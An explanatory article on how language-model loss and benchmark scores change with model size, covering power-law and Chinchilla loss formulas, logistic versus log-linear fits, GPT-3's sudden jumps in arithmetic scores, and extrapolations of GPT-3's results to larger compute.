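# How language-model benchmark scores change with model size, and how scoring can create apparent jumps

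## Parameters, loss, benchmark scores and the shapes of curves

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Larger models make better predictions, and the improvement follows a curve regular enough for developers to plan very expensive training runs around it. Most users care more about whether the model can do things like add three-digit numbers or answer questions about law, and scores on tests of these abilities improve less regularly. Some rise a little with every increase in size, while others stay near zero across several sizes and then climb steeply. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much of such a climb comes from the model itself and how much from the way the test is scored.

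### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a large amount of text. The training program compares each prediction with what actually came next and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The number of parameters, written N, is the oldest measure of a model's size. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

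Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The web pages used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. The paper's parameter count, N, excludes the embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into numbers the model can work on, because the trend with model size is cleaner without them. Other researchers include them, but the choice makes little difference for large models.

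Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. To make a prediction, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares this approximation with a full count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differ by more than about 10 percent. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations.

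How steep a score curve looks depends on whether the horizontal axis shows parameters or compute. Around the time of GPT-3, many developers trained models of every size on about the same number of tokens, so ten times the parameters meant ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing tokens in proportion to parameters, which makes ten times the parameters require a hundred times the compute. On a logarithmic axis, scores from models trained this way would spread over twice the width when plotted against compute instead of parameters, and the curve would look half as steep.

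### Loss

The standard measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Kaplan and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would result in a loss of 10.8. A model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text it has not seen, and lower is better.

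Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion and found that, as long as the training text did not run short, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (c/N)^a, with a ≈ 0.076 and c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

In a power law, multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies L by a fixed factor. The formula gives a loss of 3.37 at 10 million parameters, 2.83 at 100 million and 2.38 at a billion. Each tenfold increase takes off 16 percent and each doubling takes off 5. Converted back into probabilities, the typical chance that the model gave to the correct token goes from 3.4 percent to 5.9 to 9.3. (The constant c has no deeper meaning, since it depends on how one cuts the text into tokens.)

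Taken literally, the formula sends the loss to zero for an enormous model. Real text does not allow that, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will pick. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore used a power law plus a constant for images, video and mathematics, though for language they could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the constant. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one two years later, from more than 400 training runs, and gave model size and data a term each:

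L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term represents the unpredictability of the text itself, the second the limits of a finite model, and the third the limits of finite training. A smaller model can therefore reach a lower loss if it is trained on more data. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 1.94 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with a similar amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla also beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The claim that larger models score higher is therefore safe only within a model ladder, a set of models that differ in size but share the rest of their recipe.

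The general shape of the loss curve has held up better than its constants. A re-analysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), puts the exponent on D at 0.37 instead of 0.28. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the two-term formula is off by several percent when size and data are badly out of proportion, and reduced the errors by adding an exponent that lets the two interact. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data, and its predictions were visibly worse on runs with 50 times the compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published series of training runs and looked for other curves that fit each one at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. Far beyond the data, these curves gave estimates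 of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. There is no agreed theory for choosing between them, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists the reason for the power law as an open question. Benchmark scores are less regular than loss.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right. MMLU, one of the most widely used, covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law, and offers four possible answers to each question.

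On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing earns 25 percent, which is the test's chance level. On a test where the model has to write out the answer to a sum, the chance level is practically zero. The ceiling, or highest achievable score, is 100 percent in principle, but Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, so even a perfect model might score below 100 percent.

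To compare tests with different chance levels, researchers rescale the scores:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After this rescaling, random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. Chinchilla's 67.5 percent on MMLU becomes 0.57, and a model's 40 percent becomes 0.20. *DataComp-LM* (2024) uses the same rescaling, which it calls "centered accuracy", to average scores across 22 tasks. Chance accuracy is not always exactly one divided by the number of options, and Krajewski and colleagues estimated it by training ten very small models and averaging their scores.

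Normalising for chance changes the scale of the vertical axis but not the shape of the curve, so it cannot create or remove a jump. It does change which increases count as doublings. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25 percent on average, scores of 26, 27, 29 and 33 percent seem to rise slowly, but the part above chance doubles each time, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 percentage points.

### Four shapes on a logarithmic axis

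Charts of scores against model size use a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, because model sizes vary so widely. On a linear axis, if a model with 100 billion parameters were one metre from the origin, a model with 100 million would be one millimetre from it. In this section, x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, N, so x increases by one each time the model gets ten times larger.

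The simplest candidate is a straight line on this logarithmic axis, score = a + bx, which people call log-linear. A test score might rise from 10 to 20, 30 and then 40 percent over three tenfold increases in parameters. This looks like steady progress, but the gain per added parameter falls steeply. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion adds 9 billion and raises the score by ten points, and the next ten points take another 90 billion.

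A score can also grow exponentially in x, multiplying by a fixed factor at each step. One that doubles with every tenfold increase in size goes 1, 2, 4, 8 percent and curves upward on the chart. Exponential growth in the logarithm of N is a power law in N itself, here with an exponent of 0.30, so returns per parameter still fall. If the score is 1 percent at 1 billion parameters, gaining the next point takes 9 billion more parameters, and gaining the two after that takes another 90 billion. Returns per parameter would rise only if the score grew more than tenfold for each tenfold increase in size. Because a percentage score cannot exceed 100, an exponential can describe only the early part of a curve.

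The logistic curve has a floor and a ceiling built in:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here m is the value of x at which the score is halfway up, and k sets how steep the climb is. The floor is usually the chance level. This curve is the usual choice for test scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls it reasonable for quantities that pass from chance to saturation, but too rigid to fit many real tasks. Some measured scores have roughly this shape. Krajewski and colleagues' results on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, bend upward at low compute and downward at high compute.

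Last comes the step: chance level up to some size, well above chance beyond it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe this pattern as performance near random until a critical threshold of scale. A true step has no width, and no ladder could ever show one, because ladders have gaps. When neighbouring models differ tenfold in size, a climb that begins and ends inside the gap looks instantaneous. A logistic with a large enough k is indistinguishable from a step for the same reason. (Researchers have tried more flexible curves too, such as power laws that change slope partway.)

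### Why a short range of sizes cannot tell them apart

Well below the midpoint, the term e^(−k(x − m)) is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the logistic formula is approximately floor + (ceiling − floor) × e^(k(x − m)), an exponential rise from the floor. Close to the midpoint, the formula is very nearly a straight line with slope k(ceiling − floor)/4. A logistic curve can therefore look exponential or linear, depending on which part of it the available models cover.

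In the following invented example, the logistic curve has a floor of 0, a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at 1 trillion parameters. The exponential curve starts at the same score as the logistic and quadruples at each step. The straight line matches the logistic at 100 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

| Parameters | Logistic | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.4 | 0.4 | below 0 |
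| 1 billion | 1.5 | 1.6 | below 0 |
| 10 billion | 5.9 | 6.2 | below 0 |
| 100 billion | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 trillion | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 trillion | 80 | over 100 | 80 |
| 100 trillion | 94 | over 100 | over 100 |

Someone with only the three smallest models would have to distinguish a score of 5.9 percent from one of 6.2 percent to tell the two curves apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, the random choice of questions moves a score of that size by about 0.75 points in either direction, so the data cannot show which curve is right. Yet the curves give 50 and 100 percent for the trillion-parameter model. Someone with only the models of 100 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters would see scores of 20, 50 and 80 percent, a perfect straight line, and could not tell that the curve flattens on either side.

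The same problem arises in other fields with curves over time. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that logistic fits to things like epidemics and the spread of technologies often look impressive in hindsight but predict later data poorly unless the observations already cover both sides of the midpoint. A LessWrong post, *why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, attributes this to the force that eventually slows the growth. Its effect is too small to see early on, so the early data carry almost no information about its strength or even its mathematical form. More models of the same few sizes would help less than a few models of widely spread sizes, as *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) also advises. The problem also appears in language-model research. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a log-linear curve and a logistic one both fit well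 over the observed range of compute spent on reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers).

### Smooth loss, unsettled scores

Even if loss falls smoothly with model size, benchmark scores may not rise smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements."

Averaging is part of the reason. Suppose one in every 100,000 tokens of the test text is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0 between one model size and the next. The model has gone from getting almost every sum wrong to getting every sum right, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00005. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point, so the change would be undetectable.

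A score can also jump while the model's loss improves smoothly. Henighan and colleagues measured the probabilities that GPT-3 family models gave to different answers to "What is 6 times 4?" The smallest models gave higher probabilities to small numbers close to those in the question. Somewhat larger models began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest gave a high probability to 24. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly with model size, but a test that scores only each model's most probable answer would record a series of failures and then a success. Scoring rules that require several tokens to all be correct can make the jump sharper.

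To predict benchmark scores from loss, forecasters have to add a second curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method, which fits a power law from compute to loss and then a logistic from loss to score. That paper measures loss on the benchmark's own questions. Versions that start from the average loss on general text need a stronger assumption, that this one average is enough to predict the score on every task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* criticizes that assumption in particular. Two tasks can respond quite differently to the same fall in loss, and forecasters can't tell from the loss curve alone what shape either task's score curve will take.

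## GPT-3's eight models and the jump in arithmetic

GPT-3 usually refers to a single model with 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions and gave all eight the same tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports every model's score on every test. Scores rise fairly steadily with model size on some tests, but on others they barely change across the six or seven smallest models and then rise sharply. Those results have featured in debates about sudden jumps ever since.

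### Eight sizes, one recipe

The models have 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They share one basic design, with 12 to 96 layers, and each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Because the number of tokens is fixed, a score curve has the same slope against parameters as against training compute. The loss followed a power law in compute, as Kaplan and colleagues' earlier work had predicted, with at most a slight departure at the highest compute.

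The sizes are unevenly spaced. Each of the second through seventh models is 1.7 to 2.8 times as large as the one before it, while the eighth, with 175 billion parameters, is 13.5 times as large as the seventh, which has 13 billion.

Brown and colleagues tested every model in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the input contained only an instruction and the question. The one-shot setting added one solved example, and the few-shot setting added as many as fit into the model's 2,048-token context window, usually between 10 and 100. None of the settings changed the model's parameters. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. On arithmetic tests, the model had to write out the answer, and only the exact number counted as correct.

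*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* summarizes its results in a chart that averages 42 tests scored by accuracy. Averaging the few-shot scores listed in the paper gives 25 percent for the smallest model, then 29, 32, 34, 37, 39 and 44, and 57 percent for the largest. No size in the list looks like a threshold. Brown and colleagues warn that this average is not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". It mixes yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50 percent, with arithmetic problems, where guessing scores almost nothing.

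### Trivia and addition side by side

Scores on individual tests look very different from the average. TriviaQA consists of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. In the two-digit addition test, they had to add two random numbers below 100, and in the three-digit test, two random numbers below 1,000. The table shows the few-shot scores in percent, with the gain over the previous model next to each score. Gains are in percentage points per tenfold increase in size, so that small and large steps in size are comparable.

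| Parameters | TriviaQA | Gain per tenfold | Two-digit addition | Gain per tenfold | Three-digit addition | Gain per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | | 2.0 | | 0.15 | |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 21 | 4.1 | 5 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 30 | 3.5 | −2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 24 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 32 | 8.9 | 14 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 24 | 11.9 | 8 | 0.90 | 0 |
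| 13 billion | 57.5 | 20 | 55.5 | 151 | 8.4 | 26 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 12 | 100 | 39 | 80.4 | 64 |

To convert a gain, divide it by the base-10 logarithm of the size ratio. The step from 6.7 to 13 billion is a factor of 1.94, whose logarithm is 0.288, so the 43.6 points gained on two-digit addition become 151 points per tenfold. (The figure can exceed 100 because the step is much smaller than tenfold. At that rate, a model would need to grow by a factor of only 4.6 to go from 0 to 100 percent.)

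The TriviaQA score rises almost log-linearly with model size. It gains 20 to 32 points per tenfold increase in parameters up to 13 billion, and 12 points per tenfold increase beyond that. Part of this slowdown may come from training every model on the same amount of text, which leaves the largest model with the least text per parameter.

Accuracy on two-digit addition rises by less than 10 points over the first five steps, which together increase model size 54-fold. It then rises by 43.6 points on the next step, which roughly doubles the size. The largest model got every sum right, so the gain on the last step could not have been larger.

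Chance in the choice of questions can't explain a rise this large. All the models were tested on the same 2,000 sums, and with that many questions a score near 50 percent is uncertain by about one point. Memorisation isn't a good explanation either, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The wrong answers also often looked like failed attempts at the calculation, such as forgetting a carry.

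One weakness of the published scores is that they come from a single trained model at each size. Scores on other tests show some scatter. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the few-shot score falls from 63.2 percent at 760 million parameters to 57.0 at 1.3 billion, then rises to 78.1 at 2.7 billion. With a second set of eight models, the jump in addition might appear at a slightly larger or smaller size.

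### The widest gap in the ladder

The best-known example of a jump in these results is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a "hockey stick" graph in which accuracy stays below 1 percent for all the small models, then reaches 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. The paper presents this as an ability that appears suddenly after "several orders of magnitude of nothing".

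Three-digit addition is a worse example than two-digit addition because nearly all of its rise falls in the widest gap between model sizes, from 13 to 175 billion parameters. The rise in two-digit addition took place between two models that differ in size by less than a factor of two. Had OpenAI kept to the average spacing of the smaller models, it would have trained three more in the wide gap, at about 28, 61 and 133 billion parameters. Without them, very different curves fit the data equally well. The score may have risen steadily, by 64 points per tenfold increase in size. Or it may have risen as steeply as two-digit addition did, going from 8 to 80 percent over only a threefold increase in size. That increase could have been from 13 to 39 billion parameters, from 58 to 175 billion, or anywhere in between.

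Even the smaller models got a few three-digit problems right. The six smallest answered 3, 9, 6, 11, 15 and 18 correctly out of 2,000, while guessing a random number below 2,000 each time would get about one right. The smallest model is hard to tell apart from a guesser, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model had clearly learned something, which is too small to see on a chart with a vertical axis from 0 to 100.

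Later researchers found that apparent jumps often smooth out when more points are measured. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) tested many more models on four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, and found smooth S-curves. However, it plotted scores against a measure of general capability, and the curves fit much worse when training compute was used instead. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tested copies of models saved at intervals during training. On tasks where the finished models improved suddenly with size, scores rose gradually, if noisily, during training. Neither paper repeated GPT-3's addition tests, so how scores change between 13 and 175 billion parameters remains unknown.

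### The same sums with other prompts and other models

The position of the jump also depends on the prompt. These are the two-digit addition scores of the three largest models, in percent:

| Parameters | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |

The big rise in accuracy comes between 13 and 175 billion parameters with no examples, and between 6.7 and 13 billion with one. The 13-billion-parameter model could evidently do much more addition than its zero-shot score suggests, and Brown and colleagues conclude that adapting to the task, or at least recognising it, matters for getting the sums right. That does not explain why this model did better with one example than with fifty. At 175 billion parameters, the difference is negligible on two-digit sums, but on three-digit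 sums the model scores higher with fifty examples (80.4 percent) than with one (65.5 percent).

There is also no fixed number of parameters at which language models learn to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) tested three later models on sums of two numbers below 100. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0. The GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters got 19.6 percent at best. Pythia-6.9B trained on about as many tokens as the GPT-3 models did, so the amount of training does not explain the difference. But the training text was different, and the later test used a plus sign and an equals sign instead of words. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports between 98.5 and 100 percent on simple addition for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from three developers. The jump between 6.7 and 13 billion is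 therefore specific to OpenAI's 2020 recipe, and another series of models would show it at a different size.

The longer the numbers, the larger a GPT-3 model had to be before its accuracy on addition began to rise. The largest model scored 100 percent on two-digit addition, 80.4 on three digits, 25.5 on four and 9.3 on five, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored below half a percent on both four and five digits. A longer answer also has more digits to get wrong, and a single mistake loses all the credit. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline with much longer numbers, when leading models of 2025 were asked to add numbers of up to 100 digits and reply with just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were either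 misplaced carries, as in some of GPT-3's wrong answers, or digits added in the wrong columns.

### Tests that stayed flat

On a few tests, even the largest GPT-3 model made little or no progress. Adversarial natural language inference (ANLI) asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and its makers selected questions that earlier models got wrong. Random guessing would score 33 percent. In the few-shot setting, the seven smaller models scored between 31 and 36 percent on all three rounds of the test, and the larger of them did not consistently do better. The largest model scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 percent on the three rounds. Only the 40.2 is clearly better than chance, by nearly six standard deviations, and that improvement disappears when the model sees one example or none.

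Scores changed least with model size on reversed words, where the model sees a word spelled backwards and has to write it forwards. Out of 10,000 words, the smallest model got none right, the 13-billion-parameter model 42 and the 175-billion-parameter model 44. Brown and colleagues note that language models take in text in pieces of several letters, which makes any task about single letters harder. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same difficulty applies to words with their letters rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", where scores rose from 4.6 to 37.9 percent.

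A flat row is weak evidence that larger models will fail too. None of the seven smaller models scored above 0.4 percent on four-digit addition, so the test would have looked flat without the largest model, which got a quarter of the sums right. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MMLU, found a similar jump on that test. Few-shot GPT-3 models of up to 13 billion parameters scored 25 percent, the score expected by chance, while the 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.9 percent. The whole rise again came across the widest gap in size between consecutive models.

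### How jumps can average into a smooth curve

Ganguli and colleagues compare the contrast between single tests and the average to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Take five made-up tasks, each of which goes from 0 to 100 percent at some size and has no intermediate scores:

| Parameters | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D | Task E | Average |
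|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 billion | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each task's score jumps, but the average rises 20 points with each roughly threefold increase in model size, so it is log-linear. If tasks C, D and E all jumped between 30 and 100 billion parameters, the average would go 20, 40, 40, 40, 100, and it would jump too.

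If the score on every task jumps from 0 to 100% at some model size, the average score at a given size equals the share of tasks that have jumped by that size. The average follows a straight line if the jumps are spread evenly along the logarithmic size axis, and an S-curve if they cluster around the middle. Five tasks that all improved gradually could have the same average, so a smooth average is no evidence about the shape of the individual curves.

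GPT-3's average shows this kind of bunching. All ten arithmetic tests (addition and subtraction with two to five digits, two-digit multiplication, and sums with brackets) made their largest gain between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Their average rose from 14 to 50 percent, which accounts for 8 of the 14 points that the 42-test average gained over the same step. The average of the other 32 tests, from the smallest model to the largest, is 33, 38, 41, 44, 47, 49, 53 and 60. It rises by about 10 points per tenfold increase in parameters up to 13 billion, and by about 6 after that. The full average speeds up over the last step, from 9 points per tenfold increase to 12, only because of the arithmetic tests.

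Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth fall in loss is itself an average over small jumps. They suppose that predicting text draws on a very large number of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. The k-th most useful skill is needed for a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from b to a. Models learn the most useful skills first. A model with the first n skills still pays the higher loss on every token that needs a later one, and adding up those fractions gives approximately

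L = a + c/n^α

where c is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the loss follows a power law in model size with exponent α. With α = 0.4, for example, doubling the size removes 24 percent of the avoidable loss, although each skill arrives all at once.

Michaud and colleagues checked that this can happen by building an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a small neural network has to determine whether three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string contain an odd or even number of ones. The average loss followed a power law as the networks grew, but on any single subtask, networks failed below roughly a certain size and succeeded above it.

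Real text fits the idea less well. Michaud and colleagues also measured the loss of the Pythia models, which vary in size and were trained on about 300 billion tokens, on each of about 10 million tokens of text. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that the tokens that improved gradually depend on several skills, learned at different sizes. They may be right, but their explanation can fit almost any gradual curve if it assumes enough skills per token, so these tokens are weak evidence for it.

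The averaging argument also applies to improvement over time. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks how systems improve as they learn from their environment, and derives conditions under which jagged curves for single tasks average into a smooth S-curve. Scores on the tasks must reach their midpoints at roughly similar times and rise at similar speeds.

### The loss on the right answer

Averaging explains how the overall trend can be smooth even though addition scores jump. It doesn't show whether the ability to add itself arrives suddenly. In the same year, Henighan and colleagues found that loss on "What is 6 times 4?" fell smoothly as models grew, which is some evidence against a sudden arrival.

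Henighan and colleagues got a similar result when they asked models to name the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave no significant probability to the right names. Larger ones treated the question as one about presidents but put most of their probability on George Washington both times. Only still larger models answered both correctly. The researchers call these "phases of learning", and found that the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly through all of them. A test marked right or wrong would give the middle group no credit for the second president, although they had come closer to the answer than the smallest models.

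This is thin evidence about the addition tests because it comes from one multiplication and two questions about presidents. Henighan and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on the 2,000 sums. The short multiplication is also much easier than adding three-digit numbers, and a model might memorize it from multiplication tables. The published accuracy scores do not record how close GPT-3's wrong answers were, so readers cannot tell from them whether its additions also improved gradually before the scores rose.

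## Extrapolating GPT-3's scores with straight lines and logistic curves

GPT-3 came in eight sizes, so each of its score curves has eight points. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden extended these curves to models far more expensive than any that existed then. The post is informal but describes the method in enough detail to check. Finnveden updated it in 2022 and 2023 to compare the curves with new models.

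### Eleven groups of tests

Finnveden started from the few-shot scores and sorted the tests into eleven categories, following the GPT-3 paper. The categories are translation, factual questions, common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, completing a passage, Winograd problems (which ask what a pronoun refers to), SuperGLUE (a standard suite of eight language tests), SAT analogies, adversarial inference (ANLI), arithmetic, and scrambled words. Each category counts equally in the overall average. Counting the ten arithmetic tests as one category removes most of the late acceleration in the plain average. Equal weighting also means that the eight SuperGLUE tests together count only as much as the single analogies test.

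Finnveden then rescaled the scores so that 0 meant chance performance and 1 meant the best achievable score, rather than a perfect one. These maximums are partly guesses. Where a human score existed, Finnveden set the maximum about 5 points above it. Finnveden had no good data for translation, so assumed a maximum of 55 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

### Loss instead of parameter count

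The obvious horizontal axis is the number of parameters, which is what OpenAI used. Finnveden rejected it because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The relevant formula comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted loss to model size and data together:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³/N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10¹³/D]^0.103

For any target loss, some combination of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) minimizes the training compute, 6ND. In that combination, the number of tokens grows as N^0.74. A model with 175 billion parameters needs about 310 billion tokens, almost exactly what OpenAI used. A model with 125 million parameters needs about 1.5 billion, but OpenAI trained its smallest model on about 200 times that amount. The extra text made the small models unusually good for their size. A line through scores plotted against parameters therefore starts too high and rises too slowly,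 so it understates what a larger model with a suitable amount of data would gain.

Finnveden plotted each score against the model's measured loss instead. This assumes that two models with the same loss score about the same on the tests, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more training text. Finnveden acknowledges that the method would fail if small models trained for longer did systematically better or worse on the tests than large models trained briefly to the same loss, and expects deviations on single tests to average out.

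The axis shows the logarithm of the loss. If loss is a power law in compute, log loss is a linear function of log compute, so a curve that is straight or logistic on one axis has the same shape on the other. The axis can therefore be relabelled to show training compute instead of loss. When N and D grow in the recommended proportion, compute is proportional to L^(−22.9) under the formula above, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by a little under 10 percent.

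This conversion had a known problem, because Kaplan and colleagues had also fitted a second formula, directly from compute to loss, that contradicts the first beyond about a trillion parameters. The second formula predicts slower growth in data, and it gives losses that, according to the first, require more text than the compute budget allows a model to process even once. Finnveden used the first formula and assumed that very large models process each token once. By Finnveden's estimate, this could still understate the compute needed by up to a factor of six, and another set of constants from Kaplan and colleagues' paper would raise the estimates by a factor of two to five.

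### Three categories off the line

On this axis, the trends in most categories looked fairly straight and rose at similar speeds, while arithmetic, scrambled words and ANLI stayed flat and then turned up. A straight line through all eight points would not have described any part of the data for these three, so Finnveden fitted no straight lines to them but kept them in the average. Arithmetic and scrambled words got logistic curves instead, but ANLI did not.

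The post explains the sharp rise in arithmetic and scrambling scores by the narrowness of those tasks. Once a model starts to learn the method, it can apply it to nearly every question, whereas a reading test mixes many kinds of difficulty. Discussion of the post raised another possibility. GPT-3's tokens often span several characters, so the model first has to learn what they contain, and the sharp rise might come when it has learned enough of them. If so, models that read single digits and letters should have much smoother curves. Both explanations could be partly right, and the GPT-3 scores can't separate them.

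ANLI's questions were written to fool a model that was retrained before each new round. Finnveden judged that the largest GPT-3 model's score had barely begun to rise along the logistic curve. Because only that model scored above chance, almost any logistic curve would fit the results.

### The price of the last ten points

For the other categories, Finnveden fitted both a straight line and a logistic curve and expected them to err in opposite directions. A line keeps the same slope up to 100 percent, while real progress probably slows before then, so Finnveden distrusts the lines above 90 percent. The logistic curves start to flatten as soon as they pass 50 percent, but GPT-3's scores showed little sign of flattening, and Finnveden thought they might stay straight until 80 or 90 percent. Finnveden considers the logistic the more sensible middle guess and more likely to underestimate progress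 than to overestimate it, but calls this "really just speculation".

A worked example shows how much depends on the choice. Take a test on which a model scores 60 percent after normalising. The straight line rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The logistic runs from 0 to 100 and has the same slope at its midpoint, where the slope equals 100k/4, so k is 0.4. To find how many tenfold steps the logistic needs to get from 60 to 90 percent, take the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers at each end and divide the difference by k:

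[ln(90/10) − ln(60/40)] / 0.4 = (2.20 − 0.41) / 0.4 ≈ 4.5

| Target score | Tenfold steps, line | Compute, line | Tenfold steps, logistic | Compute, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 2.0 | 100 times | 2.5 | 280 times |
| 90 percent | 3.0 | 1,000 times | 4.5 | 30,000 times |
| 95 percent | 3.5 | 3,200 times | 6.3 | 2.2 million times |
| 99 percent | 3.9 | 7,900 times | 10.5 | 30 billion times |

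The straight line and the logistic curve nearly agree up to 80 percent, but reaching 95 percent takes about 700 times as much compute on the logistic curve as on the line. Near the top of the logistic curve, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining errors, so halving the error rate from 10 to 5 percent takes nearly two tenfold increases. On the line, the same improvement takes roughly a threefold increase.

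The slope in the example is invented but realistic. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports gains of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and about 17 on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. These figures come from many developers' models, and newer models score higher for the same compute, so they are not the slopes of a single model ladder.

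### What the 2020 forecast was

Finnveden thought that reaching close-to-optimal scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times were enough, but thought that 10,000 times "might do it" and that 100,000 to 1 million times was more likely than not to be enough.

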